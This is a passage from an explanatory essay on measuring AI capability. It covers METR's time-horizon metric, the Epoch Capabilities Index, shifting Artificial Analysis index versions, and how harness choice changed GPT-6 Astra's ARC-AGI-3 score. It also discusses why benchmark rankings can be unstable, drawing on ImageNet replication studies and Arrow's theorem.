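Another response is to measure something that already has a unit. Lizka is more comfortable with measures such as an agent's profits, the time people save by using AI, and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR has people do software tasks to see how long they take, tests models on the same tasks and fits a curve much like Epoch's:

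$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon. If *α* is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are *h* to *t*. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 20% chance of finishing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of finishing a 15-minute one. Unlike the ECI, METR measures the difficulty of each task directly, in minutes, instead of inferring it from the models' scores.

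A model with twice the time horizon of another isn't necessarily twice as capable, even though minutes have a true zero and two hours is twice as long as one. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the 426 minutes gained in one minor update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same update raised the score from 150 to 155, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

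The two measures nevertheless rank models similarly. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an *R*² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to time horizons growing 7.6-fold a year. Because the same progress looks linear on one scale and exponential on the other, the shape of either curve alone isn't evidence that progress is steady or explosive.

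The unit also depends on whom METR times. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired on tasks from METR's codebase. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might take someone who knows the code 12 minutes.

Measuring in natural units such as hours doesn't prevent saturation. By August 2026, Epoch AI was describing METR's time-horizon measure as saturated. Hours have no upper limit, but METR can only measure them with a limited set of tasks. According to Lewis, a model's horizon roughly doubles each time the share of tasks it solves rises by 6 percentage points. That would be only 12 tasks in a hypothetical set of 200. Once a model has solved most of the set, a few successes or failures can change its horizon by many hours.

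A model's fitted horizon can even fall when its results improve. When someone edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed all the short tasks it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and dropped below 50% sooner. Measuring longer horizons reliably would require longer tasks, and timing people on month-long tasks would be slow and expensive.

### Why do scores rise together?

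A single index is possible only because scores in different fields tend to rise together. This could be because models have a general ability or because developers improve models in each field separately, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. Suppose two unrelated skills each improve by 10 points per generation over five generations, with independent random variation of about 3 points. Across all the models, the scores will correlate at about 0.96 because both rise over time. Among models of the same generation, they won't correlate at all. Comparing models from the same period is therefore a better way to tell the two explanations apart.

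Such comparisons show some specialization. Ho and colleagues looked for models that did better or worse than their overall capability predicted. Claude models tended to beat the prediction on SWE-bench Verified, and several fell short of it on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's models tended to do the reverse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were optimizing for different things.

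Other results suggest that skills do carry over between domains. Models have improved on Epoch AI's benchmark of puzzles from a game it keeps secret, although their developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild software from scratch, they do almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Separate work on each field would not easily explain these results. But both benchmarks test precise reasoning about well-defined rules, so they don't show that models that are better at programming are also better at legal work.

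Both explanations are probably partly right. Epoch AI also suggests a more specific cause, that models can now reason coherently over longer stretches of text. That would help with a long proof, a large program or a thick case file.

The choice of tests also affects how general the shared factor looks. Lewis compares this with IQ tests, which make human ability look more uniform because their designers avoid questions that depend on specialized knowledge. An index built mainly from mathematics, coding and reasoning tests may likewise show a strong common factor that has little to do with skills such as placing the right order in a patient's record.

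### Two indexes with different leaders

In September 2026, two well-known indexes ranked different models first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the ECI. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that it was 5 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
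|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 |
| Epoch's software engineering score | 164 | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, v4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, v4.3 | 53 | 53 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67 | 70 |

Epoch's 2-point gap is smaller than the usual margin of error for leading models and equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace. Epoch's scores for single fields are more useful to a buyer. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering. Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents also ranked Fable 5.1 first, so the two organizations agreed more about coding than about which model was better overall.

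Artificial Analysis's own ranking changed within a short time. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, added two tests of professional work and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. Fable 5.1 still led. The next version, v4.3, replaced a customer-support test with AutomationBench and adopted a harder edition of Terminal-Bench. Fable 5.1 and Astra then tied at 53. Astra scored 7.1 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the new Terminal-Bench, which has a weight of 10%, so that test gave Astra a 0.7-point advantage in the index. Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Because the totals were tied, a small shift in weight between these tests could have decided which model came first.

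The meaning of a score also changes between versions. Astra's score dropped from 61 to 53 because the tests got harder, and Artificial Analysis lists it at 57 on a later version.

Despite the tie, the models differed in ways that would matter to a customer. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.1 ahead by 58 to 52 in medicine and health but only by 60 to 59 in law. A hospital would have more reason than a law firm to pay the higher price, although neither should choose on these numbers alone. The models' successors also had similar ECI scores, but Hong found that Fable 5.2 led by 17 points on Epoch's own work, while GDPx ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first.

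An index also has to account for abilities that some models lack. As Lewis understands it, the ECI leaves out vision tests for models that can't process images. Giving those models a zero on these tests would make them look worse at reasoning than they are, but omitting them hides a limitation that would rule the models out for many jobs.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Even on a single test, a model's score depends on the harness it runs in. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

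With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is just as clear at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
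|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum added 24 points with the standard harness and almost nothing with the adapter. A researcher's conclusion about how much extra reasoning matters on this test would therefore depend on which setup they used. More reasoning also lowered the cost, because the model solved the games in fewer actions.

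OpenAI used the 99.9% figure in its announcement and described the test as saturated. That reasonably describes what a customer can get from Astra with its reasoning preserved. The standard harness treats models from different companies more alike, but it may disadvantage models that work best with access to their earlier reasoning. A fair ranking would require testing rival models with their own adapters.

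Such differences can distort a combined scale. On a test with a slope of 1, the gap between 62.7% and 98.6% equals 3.7 units of capability, the same as the gap between 50% and about 98%. Ho and colleagues took some of their scores from outside sources that did not use the same harness for every model. With many tests per model, a few inflated scores distort the scale less, but averaging won't remove the advantage of a developer that always reports its best setup.

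### Can rankings hold up where scores don't?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who ran some of the earlier experiments on training for the test, argues that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, not for the scores themselves. Quanta Magazine quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". They have well-known faults but have still guided researchers toward better methods.

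Much of the evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. For *ImageNot* (2024), Salaudeen and Hardt made a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. When they trained well-known model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. In these studies, ImageNet scores were a good guide to which design was best, but not to how accurate a model would be on other data.

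Rankings of language models may be less dependable than those in the ImageNet experiments. Every model in those experiments had trained on the same data, whereas AI companies choose their own training data and mostly keep it secret. Giving every model the same additional training before the test, as in Hardt's earlier work, makes benchmark rankings agree more, but few outsiders can retrain the leading commercial models. Without this shared training, rankings can change a great deal, as they did between GDPval's public tasks and Mercor's held-out ones.

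Rankings are also hard to combine, because adding other models can change which of two models comes out ahead. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and B beats A on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two models that rank below both A and B on the first two tests but between them on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B is now ahead, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed.

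The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that adding a losing candidate should not change the order of the others. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Zhang and Hardt treat models as the candidates and tests as the voters. For seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, they measured how much the tests disagreed about the ranking, which they call diversity, and how much the overall ranking moved after changes that should not matter. The more diverse a benchmark was, the more easily irrelevant changes altered its result.

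If tests in medicine, law and logistics all rank the models in the same order, no choice of weights can change the overall ranking, but the extra tests add little, and a buyer could use any one of the three. When the tests disagree, each one adds information, but the overall ranking depends on how much weight each gets. Somebody has to choose those weights, and a hospital has no reason to want the same ones as a delivery company.
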